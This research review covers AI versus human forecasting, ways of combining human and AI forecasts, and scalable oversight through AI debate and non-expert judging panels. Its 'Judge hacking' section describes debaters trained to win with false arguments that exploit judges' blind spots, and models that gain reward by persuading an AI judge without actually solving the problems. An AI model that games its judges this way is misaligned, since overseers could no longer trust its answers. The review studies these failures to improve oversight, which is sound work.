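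One likely reason is that good forecasters start from how often things have happened before and expect most things to stay the same. This habit usually helps on other subjects, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in FutureEval's spring season resolved "no". In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. On AI progress, the habit leads people and bots to make the same mistake, so averaging their forecasts can't remove it.

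Experts' forecasts for human-level AI have also moved sharply. Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND report that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two large surveys a year apart. One such change could be a reasonable response to surprising news, but repeated changes in the same direction suggest that forecasters are reacting too slowly. If they can predict that they will move their estimates earlier again next year, they should move them now.

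### What this means for forecasts of AI risk

People often cite collective forecasts in debates about how dangerous AI is. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. Nobody can check these numbers now, so their authority comes from the forecasters' record on other questions. That record is excellent on short-term geopolitics but poor on AI progress, which is more relevant here.

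A panel that underestimates AI progress may still be right about the overall risk. Suppose it gives a 20% chance that AI will gain some dangerous ability by 2030, and a 5% chance that a catastrophe follows if it does. The overall risk is then 1%. If the panel underestimated progress and the first number should have been 80%, the risk rises to 4%. But the panel may also have overestimated how easily the ability would lead to a catastrophe. If the second number should have been 1.25%, the overall risk is still 1%.

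Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right, even though AI became much more capable than they expected. Forecasters may be better at judging how slowly institutions and economies change than how quickly AI improves. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat ForecastBench's human benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. AI drew level in July 2026, so all three groups may have predicted too late a date, though the superforecasters were the closest. Some forecasting experts told Alexander that they don't see AI progress as an anomaly.

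A forecast that AI won't be able to do something dangerous for several years is weak reassurance, because forecasters have repeatedly expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. A few months before a Millennium Problem was solved, forecasters still put the chance at 5%, so a planner who relied on them would probably have had no warning. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several plausible futures, including ones in which AI advances quickly, and deciding in advance which developments should trigger a change of plan. One of their examples is AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help.

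Forecasters can still help choose what to watch for. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find questions whose answers would reveal the most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated that risk under each possible answer. On average, the new questions that would resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). This measures how much the eight expected to change their estimates, so it can't show whether those changes would be correct. But people who disagree about the risk by 2100 could check the answers to these questions by 2030.

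## Do people and AI together forecast better than either alone?

A combination of human and AI forecasts can be more accurate than either alone, but usually only when a formula combines them. When researchers collect the two forecasts separately and weight them by past results, the combined forecast is often slightly more accurate than the better of the two. People who see an AI's answer before making the final decision usually do better than people without AI, but worse than the AI alone if the AI is the better forecaster.

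### What a second forecast is worth

Someone who already has an AI's forecasts could replace them with a crowd's or combine the two. The crowd's replacement advantage is the AI's Brier score minus the crowd's. Its combination value is the AI's Brier score minus that of the best possible mixture of the two.

For each question, let d be the crowd's forecast minus the AI's, and let e be the AI's forecast minus the outcome. If the mixture gives the crowd a weight of w, its forecast is the AI's plus wd, and its error is e + wd. Writing E for the average over many questions, the mixture's Brier score is

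E[(e + wd)²] = E[e²] + 2wE[de] + w²E[d²].

The first term is the AI's own score, and the other two are the crowd's effect on it. The score is lowest where its slope, 2E[de] + 2wE[d²], is zero. This gives

best weight = −E[de] / E[d²]

gain = E[de]² / E[d²].

The sign of E[de] shows whether the crowd tends to disagree with the AI in the right direction. If the AI gives a merger an 80% chance and the crowd gives it 60%, d is −0.2. If the merger fails, e is 0.8 and de is −0.16. If it goes through, e is −0.2 and de is +0.04. The crowd deserves some weight if these products average less than zero.

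Suppose E[d²] is 0.04, a typical disagreement of about 20 percentage points, and E[de] is −0.01. The best weight is then 0.25 and the gain is 0.0025. If the AI alone scores 0.10, the mixtures score as follows.

| Weight on the crowd | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% (AI alone) | 0.1000 |
| 10% | 0.0984 |
| 25% | 0.0975 |
| 50% | 0.1000 |
| 75% | 0.1075 |
| 100% (crowd alone) | 0.1200 |

The crowd forecasts slightly worse than the AI (its replacement advantage is −0.02), but an average that gives the crowd a quarter of the weight scores 2.5% better than the AI alone. A quarter is the best weight here. Adding the crowd improves the score if its weight is less than twice the best weight and worsens it if the weight is more, so an equal average scores the same as the AI alone.

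The same algebra shows when a weaker crowd is worth adding. The crowd's error is e + d, so its Brier score exceeds the AI's by 2E[de] + E[d²]. If this gap is smaller than E[d²], then E[de] is negative and the crowd is worth adding. In the example, the gap is 0.02 and E[d²] is 0.04, so the crowd is worth adding. If the typical disagreement were only 10 points, E[d²] would be 0.01, and a crowd with the same gap would not be.

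If the two sources are equally accurate, the best weight for each is one half, and averaging them improves the Brier score by E[d²]/4, where d is the difference between their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute can no longer find a significant difference in accuracy between the best AI systems and superforecasters. If the two really are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would improve the Brier score by 0.0025 for a typical disagreement of 10 percentage points, and by 0.01 for one of 20 points. ForecastBench can't show how much they disagree, because the superforecasters and the newest systems answered different questions.

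### A weaker source that helped

Tiwari and colleagues tested the reverse, adding AI forecasts to existing ones from markets, crowds and statistical models. Their small AI models were much less accurate than the existing forecasts, but mixing the two still improved the Brier score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%) over the existing forecasts alone. They calculated each mixture's weights only from questions that had already resolved, as a real user would have to.

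The models helped most where few people had taken part. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, the models received about 20% of the weight on average, compared with about 3% in the busiest quarter. The improvement was 0.0048 on the forecasting site INFER but only 0.0004 on Polymarket, where it could have been zero. A big crowd may already have most of the information a model could add, though busy questions could also differ from quiet ones in other ways.

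The models made all these forecasts after the fact. Tiwari and colleagues used only questions from at least 31 days after each model's stated training cutoff, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of leaked answers. They also set aside 1,173 later questions as a final check. The mixture improved the score by 0.0023 on those questions, but the 95% interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so the check was inconclusive.

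That set was probably too small. Based on the spread in the main results, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.0025 requires roughly 2,200 questions.

### When people have the last word

The best-known evidence against combining people and AI is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It compared each combination with the people alone and the AI alone, measuring differences in standard deviations so that it could compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone.

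The average includes both gains and losses. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that found both patterns using the same set-up. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%.

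Slight overconfidence in their own judgment is enough to explain people's result on hotel reviews. If the errors were independent, the AI would have been right in more than two thirds of its disagreements with people. Someone who overruled it at random in just over a fifth of those disagreements would have been 69% accurate. In the bird task, people seem to have known enough to recognise many of the AI's mistakes.

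In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The review is therefore mostly about how well people judge when to trust an AI, and it offers little evidence about using a formula to combine independent forecasts. It also compares each combination with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher alone. This standard is slightly too strict because, when the two are about equally good, it favours the one that got lucky in the experiment.

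*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. Across 420 papers, combinations beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, combinations fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, even though people can question generative AI and ask for its reasons. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so there may be errors in the details. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

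### Forecasters with an AI assistant

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six numbers, such as how many migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe in December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Some people could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened. A control group had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

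People with the good assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the overconfident one had 28% less. A question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network distorted this comparison, perhaps because some people confused it with Bitcoin's price. Without that question, the reductions were 41% and 29%. The table excludes that question and gives errors on a common scale, where lower is better.

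| Assistant | Average person's error | Error of the group's median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker chatbot, no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The overconfident assistant made its average user more accurate but nearly doubled the error of the group's median. It probably pushed many people in the same wrong direction, so their errors no longer cancelled out. Someone who checked only whether the assistant helped individuals would have approved it. But these results leave out the Bitcoin question, which the researchers hadn't planned to exclude, and the remaining five questions are very few. With all six, the overconfident assistant's users had the most accurate median.

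The experiment shows that a 2023 chatbot could help ordinary people forecast. It didn't compare people using the chatbot with the chatbot alone, so it can't show that the people contributed anything. Schoenegger and colleagues suggested that forecasting could develop as chess did, where human help improved the best programs for about a decade and then stopped being useful.

A Berkeley pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), did include AI on its own. Students and local adults worked in teams of three on Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. People without AI averaged a Brier score of 0.147. Four models working alone averaged 0.055, and the market price scored 0.035. The 42 people who worked with a model averaged about 0.136, barely better than people without one and much worse than the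 models alone.

In Ming's main finding, nine of those 42 people went back and forth with the model, looking for what it or the market might have missed, and scored 0.038. Another 24 mostly adopted the model's answer and scored 0.104. The last nine used the model to check a guess they had already made and scored 0.317, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The first nine also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives.

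This is weak evidence that people improved on AI. Ming waited until after the sessions to group people by how they had worked, and people in the same team were not independent cases. The best group scored slightly worse than the market price, so anyone who copied that price would have scored about as well. The pilot also didn't fix when people made their forecasts relative to the market. Ming is planning a larger study that will assign people to ways of working where possible.

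### Crowds with human and AI members

Researchers can also pool answers from people and models instead of giving people an AI assistant. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, did this with a task that had clear answers but wasn't forecasting. They took real news headlines about social groups and reversed some of them, so that a headline about men being better off than women became one about women being better off than men. People and 18 language models judged which headlines were genuine.

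The average model was right 61% of the time and the average person 55%, but the models' mistakes overlapped more than people's did. Abels and Lenaerts measured this overlap with a statistic that is 0 when two judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they overlap as much as possible. It averaged 0.86 between models, 0.39 between people and 0.55 in mixed groups. Because mistakes overlapped less in mixed groups than between models, adding a person should be able to improve a group of models that are individually more accurate.

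Whether the person did so depended on how the answers were pooled. The table gives the accuracy of groups of eight. The "strong models" are those that scored highest on a standard knowledge test.

| Group | Plain average | Learned weights | Weights learned for each topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Strong models | 65.4% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| People and strong models | 67.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

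With a plain average, the mixed group was less accurate than GPT-4o alone, which scored 72.1%. Adding people to randomly chosen models even lowered the plain average's accuracy slightly, from 65.2% to 64.1%. Learned weights let the group rely on the members who had done well on other headlines. Separate weights for each topic also accounted for the fact that someone good at headlines about age might be poor at ones about ethnicity. Abels and Lenaerts tested the weights on headlines they hadn't used to set them.

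The best mixed group beat the best group of models by about 6 percentage points, a large gain. But the models are now about two years old, and all the headlines came from one collection. The method also needs a record of each person's earlier answers, which is practical for a standing panel but not for a crowd that meets once.

A market is another way to weight human and machine forecasts, although it gives more weight to traders with more money. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues ran markets in 2023 on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies (*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, 2026). Their automated traders, which were not language models, had learned from 402 earlier replications, using features such as a paper's statistics and where it appeared. In the mixed markets, they traded alongside researchers from the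 relevant field.

Fifteen findings each had a human market, an automated market and a mixed one. On average, the final price was 0.443 from the outcome in the human markets, 0.453 in the mixed markets and 0.484 in the automated ones. Average distance can reward exaggerated forecasts, so the Brier score is a fairer measure. The Brier scores calculated from the published prices are 0.244 for the human markets, 0.258 for the mixed markets and 0.262 for the automated ones. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so none of the markets did much better than that, and 15 findings are too few to rank them.

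The mixed markets did not adjust each side's influence according to its accuracy. Instead, the organisers gave each automated trader $500 and each person $25 per market, and adjusted other settings, such as how far each trade moved the price, to balance the two sides' influence. The automated traders never put the chance of replication below 61% for any of the 30 findings in the full study, although 13 of those findings failed to replicate. They had learned so little about individual papers that they could add little to what the researchers knew.

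In the contest to pick successful Kickstarter projects, Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's ranking with the best model's. The combined ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual order, compared with 0.74 for the model alone. Combining the best model with a second strong model instead raised the correlation to 0.77, though that gain could easily be luck. Averaging the rankings of all the models, or of everyone who took part, did worse than the best model alone.

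Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgment to a stronger AI's forecasts makes them worse. But they tested only standard pooling rules, not weights learned from earlier contests. The investor's correlation was only 0.45, so giving the investor and the model equal weight was likely to hurt. A smaller weight might have helped, as a 25% weight did in the example where a 50% weight gained nothing. But with only one contest of 30 projects, nobody could have known the right weight in advance.

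### Keeping the forecasts independent

Seeing another forecast first can make a forecaster more accurate but leave it with less to add to that forecast. Tiwari and colleagues repeated their test after showing the models the existing market, crowd or statistical forecast. The models' own Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098. But their forecasts also moved closer to the ones they had seen, and the most they could add to those forecasts fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072.

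*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises an experiment in which language models' forecasts became 17% to 28% more accurate when the models saw the median human forecast. That helps if people will read only the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the model improved on the human median, because a model can become more accurate just by moving towards a better forecast.

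People and models that forecast independently can still make similar errors, because they often learn from the same reports. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human and GPT-5 forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments and found a correlation of 0.22 between their errors. The reported correlation on ForecastBench questions was 0.96, but that figure is hard to trust because the human forecasts had an error of 0.514, about twice that of always answering 50%.

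Byun and Wilder also show why shared errors are a particular problem when someone doesn't know how good an AI is. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to go the same way as the person's, giving the AI a small enough weight is certain to help on average. If their errors do tend to go the same way, agreement may only mean that both have made the same mistake. The person can then be sure of a benefit only if the AI is informative enough, and the person's own judgment poor enough, to make up for the shared errors. A good record of past results largely removes the problem, because the person can use it to work out how much weight to give the AI.

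Byun and Wilder tried to make GPT-5's errors less like people's by changing its instructions, for example by telling it to correct people's likely mistakes. Only one of 12 attempts turned a positive correlation between the errors into a negative one. That attempt asked for contrarian reasoning on the social science experiments, and the correlation went from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own error rose by 23%, yet adding its forecasts to the human ones now cut the error by about 6%, compared with 3% before. With 43 experiments, that difference could be luck, but it shows how making a forecaster less accurate can make it more useful in a combined forecast. Xu and colleagues make the same point about groups of models, where a weaker model with different errors can add more than a stronger one whose forecasts repeat those of the others.

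Good Judgment argues that the best forecasts will come from "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". Mathematically, combining the two should help if they are about equally accurate and still disagree. A fair test would have superforecasters and a frontier system record their forecasts separately, then combine them with weights learned from earlier questions. This test is becoming harder to run because top forecasters already use AI in their research. If they consult it before recording a first forecast, combining their forecast with the AI's may partly count the AI's forecast twice.

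## Can a panel of non-experts judge between AI arguments?

Non-experts can judge between two AI systems' arguments a little better than by guessing. In a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, panels of three people picked the true statement 65% of the time after reading a debate, up from 46% before it. The panels reached that result by voting, and discussion did not improve it. The AI systems had not been trained to exploit the judges' weaknesses, so panels might do worse against systems that had.

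A forecaster can wait to see what happens, but when an AI recommends a treatment or reports that code is safe, someone may have to accept or reject its answer immediately, without being able to work out the right answer themselves.

### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to use one AI to expose another's mistakes. The organiser takes a question with two possible answers and assigns each AI one of the answers to defend. The AIs write opening arguments, then reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds. A judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. If the debate is part of training, the AI that convinces the judge earns a reward.

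Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it will score 50%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also compares debate with a judge answering alone.

A judge may be able to settle a debate without being able to answer the question, because checking one disputed point is easier than solving the whole problem. Suppose an AI says that 1,024 payments add up to £5 million, and its opponent says this is wrong. The first AI has to give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half to split next.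 After ten rounds, they are arguing about a single payment, which the judge can compare with the receipt without having to add up the whole list.

Most arguments don't divide so neatly. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many plausible steps that even the opposing debater can't find the faulty one. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) proposes a form of debate meant to reduce this problem.

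Debate also depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) predicts that penalising debaters caught lying will become more useful as debaters improve. But a dishonest debater may convince the judge that its honest opponent is the liar. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that language models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour, which would help judges reach the truth whenever the model's view is correct. However, the judges in that study were also language models, and the questions had no agreed answers.

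The best early results came from experiments in which judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read and quote from. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. After debate, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

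Debate has helped less when the judge could already see everything relevant. Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges and found that, when no information was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

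### What 507 judges decided

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested human judges on ten science and technology topics, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements on each topic, one true and one false. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 participants came from an online recruitment site and agreed not to look anything up.

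Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with the false belief. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they chose again.

In one debate, the honest debater correctly argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other falsely claimed that it funded some research and gave up because such flights weren't viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this without knowing any aviation law.

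| What the judges did | Right at the start | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Read a debate, then judged a related pair of statements | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Read a debate, then talked with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then talked with two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
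| Panels of three, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Panels of three, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Of the 92 people who only read a debate and judged the same statements again, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed the other way. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, a persuasive AI with no opponent, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. They became no more accurate overall, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, more than in the debate group.

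The debate group improved by 16 percentage points, but only 53 of its 92 members were right at the end, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The two groups that later held discussions also read debates first, and their accuracy rose by only 11 and 4 points after reading them. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48%) were right before the debate and 190 (59%) were right afterwards. This gain of about 10 points is a better estimate of how much debate helped individuals than the headline 16, and it is hard to explain by chance.

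Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had earlier tested judges with prior beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Their human judges' accuracy improved less than that of the judges in Carro and colleagues' study, but it started out higher.

### What voting added

The panel members in this experiment never met. After collecting the answers, the researchers put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. Under weighted voting, more confident people's votes counted for more. If two people chose one statement with confidence of 40 and 45, and the third chose the other with 95, the third person's choice would win by 95 to 85.

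Majority voting did about as well as the jury theorem predicts. If three judges are each right 59% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 63% of the time, almost exactly the panels' accuracy after the debate. Before the debate, members were right slightly less than half the time, so voting made the panels less accurate than their members. Because voting lowered the starting score and raised the final one, the panels improved by 19 points while their members individually improved by 13, which made the debate look more effective.

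Weighting the votes produced 47 correct verdicts out of 72, compared with 45 for majority voting. Choosing between the two methods would require a much larger test.

Panel members' prior beliefs affected accuracy more than the debate did. Weighted voting was right 86% of the time in the half of panels where most members started with the true general belief, and 44% of the time in the half where most started with the false one. Debate improved both kinds of panel, but the 42-point gap between them is about twice the average improvement. An organiser who doesn't know the answer can't tell which kind of panel they have assembled.

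These panels couldn't replace an AI on such questions. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, was right about 85% of the time before it read any debate. A panel is more useful if people suspect that the AI is lying, since they can't rely on its answer. Panel members' confidence may help an organiser decide which verdicts to trust. Carro and colleagues tested this by keeping only the individual judgments made with confidence of at least 85, which meant discarding 72% of them. About three quarters of the remaining judgments were right.

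The test was easier than real supervision in some ways. The questions were about single facts, not long chains of reasoning, and anyone with a search engine could have answered many of them. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

### Discussion and conformity

In the human discussions, two to four people talked in an online chat room for three to ten minutes while one of the researchers encouraged everyone to take part. They didn't have to agree, and each gave a separate final answer. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy stayed almost the same. The students in Zurich who saw one another's guesses also became more confident without becoming more accurate as a group.

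In the hybrid discussions, one person joined two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite statements. The person didn't know who or what the others were. Accuracy rose by 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

To study conformity more closely, Carro and colleagues set up panels of three or seven AI judges. They gave each judge a general belief, either true or false, in its instructions, and divided the beliefs so that one side outnumbered the other by one judge. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others combined several models that had been given different personal backgrounds. After reading the debate, the judges exchanged arguments and voted again. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed sides when they didn't have to reach agreement.

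| AI panel | Minority judges with the true belief who gave up the right answer | Minority judges with the false belief who moved to it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges with the right answer switched answers more often than judges with the wrong one. The difference within those panels could be chance, but the contrast with mixed panels of seven is too large to be chance (p < 0.001). Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%. Because those panels varied both the models and their invented backgrounds, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

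Requiring uniform panels of three to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it couldn't agree, which happened 4.1% of the time and may explain most of the drop. Using seven judges instead of three didn't reliably help under any rule. All the judges were AIs, so people in a minority might not give way in the same pattern.

### Judge hacking

An AI trained through debate is rewarded for convincing the judge, whether or not it is right. If some false arguments reliably work on people, training will make the AI use them more often. Researchers call this judge hacking. It doesn't require the AI to understand human psychology, because training reinforces whatever arguments have won before.

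A judge who is nearly always right can still be easy to exploit. Suppose the total in the dispute over 1,024 payments is correct, but the judge will misread one smudged receipt. Someone checking one payment at random would almost certainly miss it. A dishonest opponent who knows about the smudge can challenge the half that contains it at every step, until the case depends on that receipt. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute analyses a version of debate in which one side may rewrite a small share of the judge's answers (*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*). The other side can win only with an argument that holds despite those errors, such as one that also checks the payment against a bank statement.

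AI judges can be persuaded to accept wrong answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Google DeepMind team trained models on mathematics problems using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. A model trained without an opponent learned to earn higher rewards by convincing the judge instead of solving the problems correctly. Training through debate reduced this judge hacking. But *Debate with self play best of n optimization* found some judge hacking even without training, when researchers chose the best of several arguments.

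Human judges also have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested whether adding rhetorical tricks to one side of a debate gives that side an advantage, and concluded that cognitive biases compromise debate as a safety method.

In a 2026 paper discussed by Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued that diverse juries could make judge hacking harder. The jury theorem implies that a jury is harder to fool than a single judge if a trick works on fewer than half of people, but easier to fool if it works on more than half. A debater trained against juries would therefore learn to use tricks that work on most people.

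Diversity helps when different people fall for different tricks. If a page of equations persuaded 90% of engineers but only 10% of lawyers and nurses, it would win over a majority of three engineers 97% of the time, but a majority of one engineer, one lawyer and one nurse only 17% of the time. To persuade the mixed panel, the debater would need an argument that also works on lawyers or nurses.

There is still little evidence that a panel of non-experts can judge between AI arguments. Carro and colleagues didn't compare diverse and uniform human panels, and they tested voting only with uniform AI panels. Their debaters defended statements the researchers had chosen, whereas a trained debater could search for the false claims a particular jury was most likely to believe.

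A jury can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes or supply knowledge that its members lack. If one debater invents a scientific paper and the jurors can't look it up, adding jurors won't reveal that it's fake. If neither AI knows the answer, the jury may only learn which argument sounds better. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment, limited attention and limited expertise among the main bottlenecks in supervising AI. A diverse jury may reduce the effect of bias, but it uses more of people's limited attention because several jurors have to read each debate.

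### When people already believe the AI

People who supervise an AI often know its answer and expect it to be right. This encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Standard consultancy experiments don't measure the problem well, because their consultants are wrong half the time. A real system may be right on most questions, in which case someone who always agrees with it will score well without checking anything.

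In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they could talk to it before answering. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a 3-point loss in accuracy on the questions it got right would cancel a 9-point gain on those it got wrong.

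In a second study, participants researched the model's longer answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Searching for evidence is therefore not enough to protect people from an AI's mistakes, perhaps because they look for evidence that supports the AI's answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the first sandwiching trial, in which people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone. On factual questions, people who sent more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. They may have asked more about harder questions, so this doesn't prove that longer conversations hurt accuracy. But it fits a simpler explanation of the trial's success, that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model.

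A person can outperform a model by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest, even without noticing a flaw in its reasoning. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, which are as hard for the model as the others. The person gets that 20% right, plus 70% of the remainder, for a total of 76%. If the model improves to 95%, the person scores 96% with the same strategy. The gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

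### Using people's different mistakes

People still catch some errors that strong models miss. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception by an AI, checking facts and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Three people judged each item separately, and their most common answer became the panel's answer.

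Without assistance, the panels were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The panels were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. Mistakes were also less correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between two models (0.60).

The 78% is a generous estimate of what people could add, because it assumes that someone always knows when to believe them over the AI. With that knowledge, even coin flips would help, since they would be right on about half of the yes-or-no questions that the AI gets wrong. The researchers also chose tasks on which their screening models scored below 70%, so people may have less to add on tasks that AI handles well.

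Shi and colleagues tried to capture this potential gain with formulas, most of them based on confidence, for choosing between the panel and the AI. Across 260 combinations of task, method and model, the best formula averaged 0.3 points worse than using whichever of the two was more accurate. People and AI made different mistakes, but the formulas didn't reliably show which one was wrong.

AI assistance made people worse at catching the AI's errors. In one version, they saw up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy barely changed, but on items that Sonnet got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another, Gemini divided the task into smaller parts and filled in many of the answers for people to review. Overall accuracy rose by 2 points, but accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

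People working alone recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, but only 81.2% when they saw the possible answers and 84.9% when Gemini divided the task. They also became better at approving safe plans, so the average partly hid this decline. The researchers didn't design these comparisons to establish cause and effect, but forecasters who saw another forecast first also had less to add to it.

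### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient doesn't have a heart problem without knowing what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such partial judgments.

Suppose an AI decides whether each of 400 patients has a disease of the heart, lungs, kidneys or nerves. For each patient, the organiser picks one of four specialists at random and asks only whether the disease belongs to that specialist's field. On average, 100 answers will be yes and 300 will be no. If the AI chose the field that the specialist ruled out in 30 of those 300 cases, those 30 choices are definite errors.

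The AI must have made other errors that this check missed. A wrong diagnosis falls in one of three wrong fields, and the specialist who said no was equally likely to come from any of them. The check therefore catches about one error in three, so the 30 errors it found imply about 90 in total. The AI's estimated accuracy is 210 out of 300, or 70%. In general, if there are K options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one in a share q of cases, the estimate is

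accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Here q is 270/300, or 0.9, and 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

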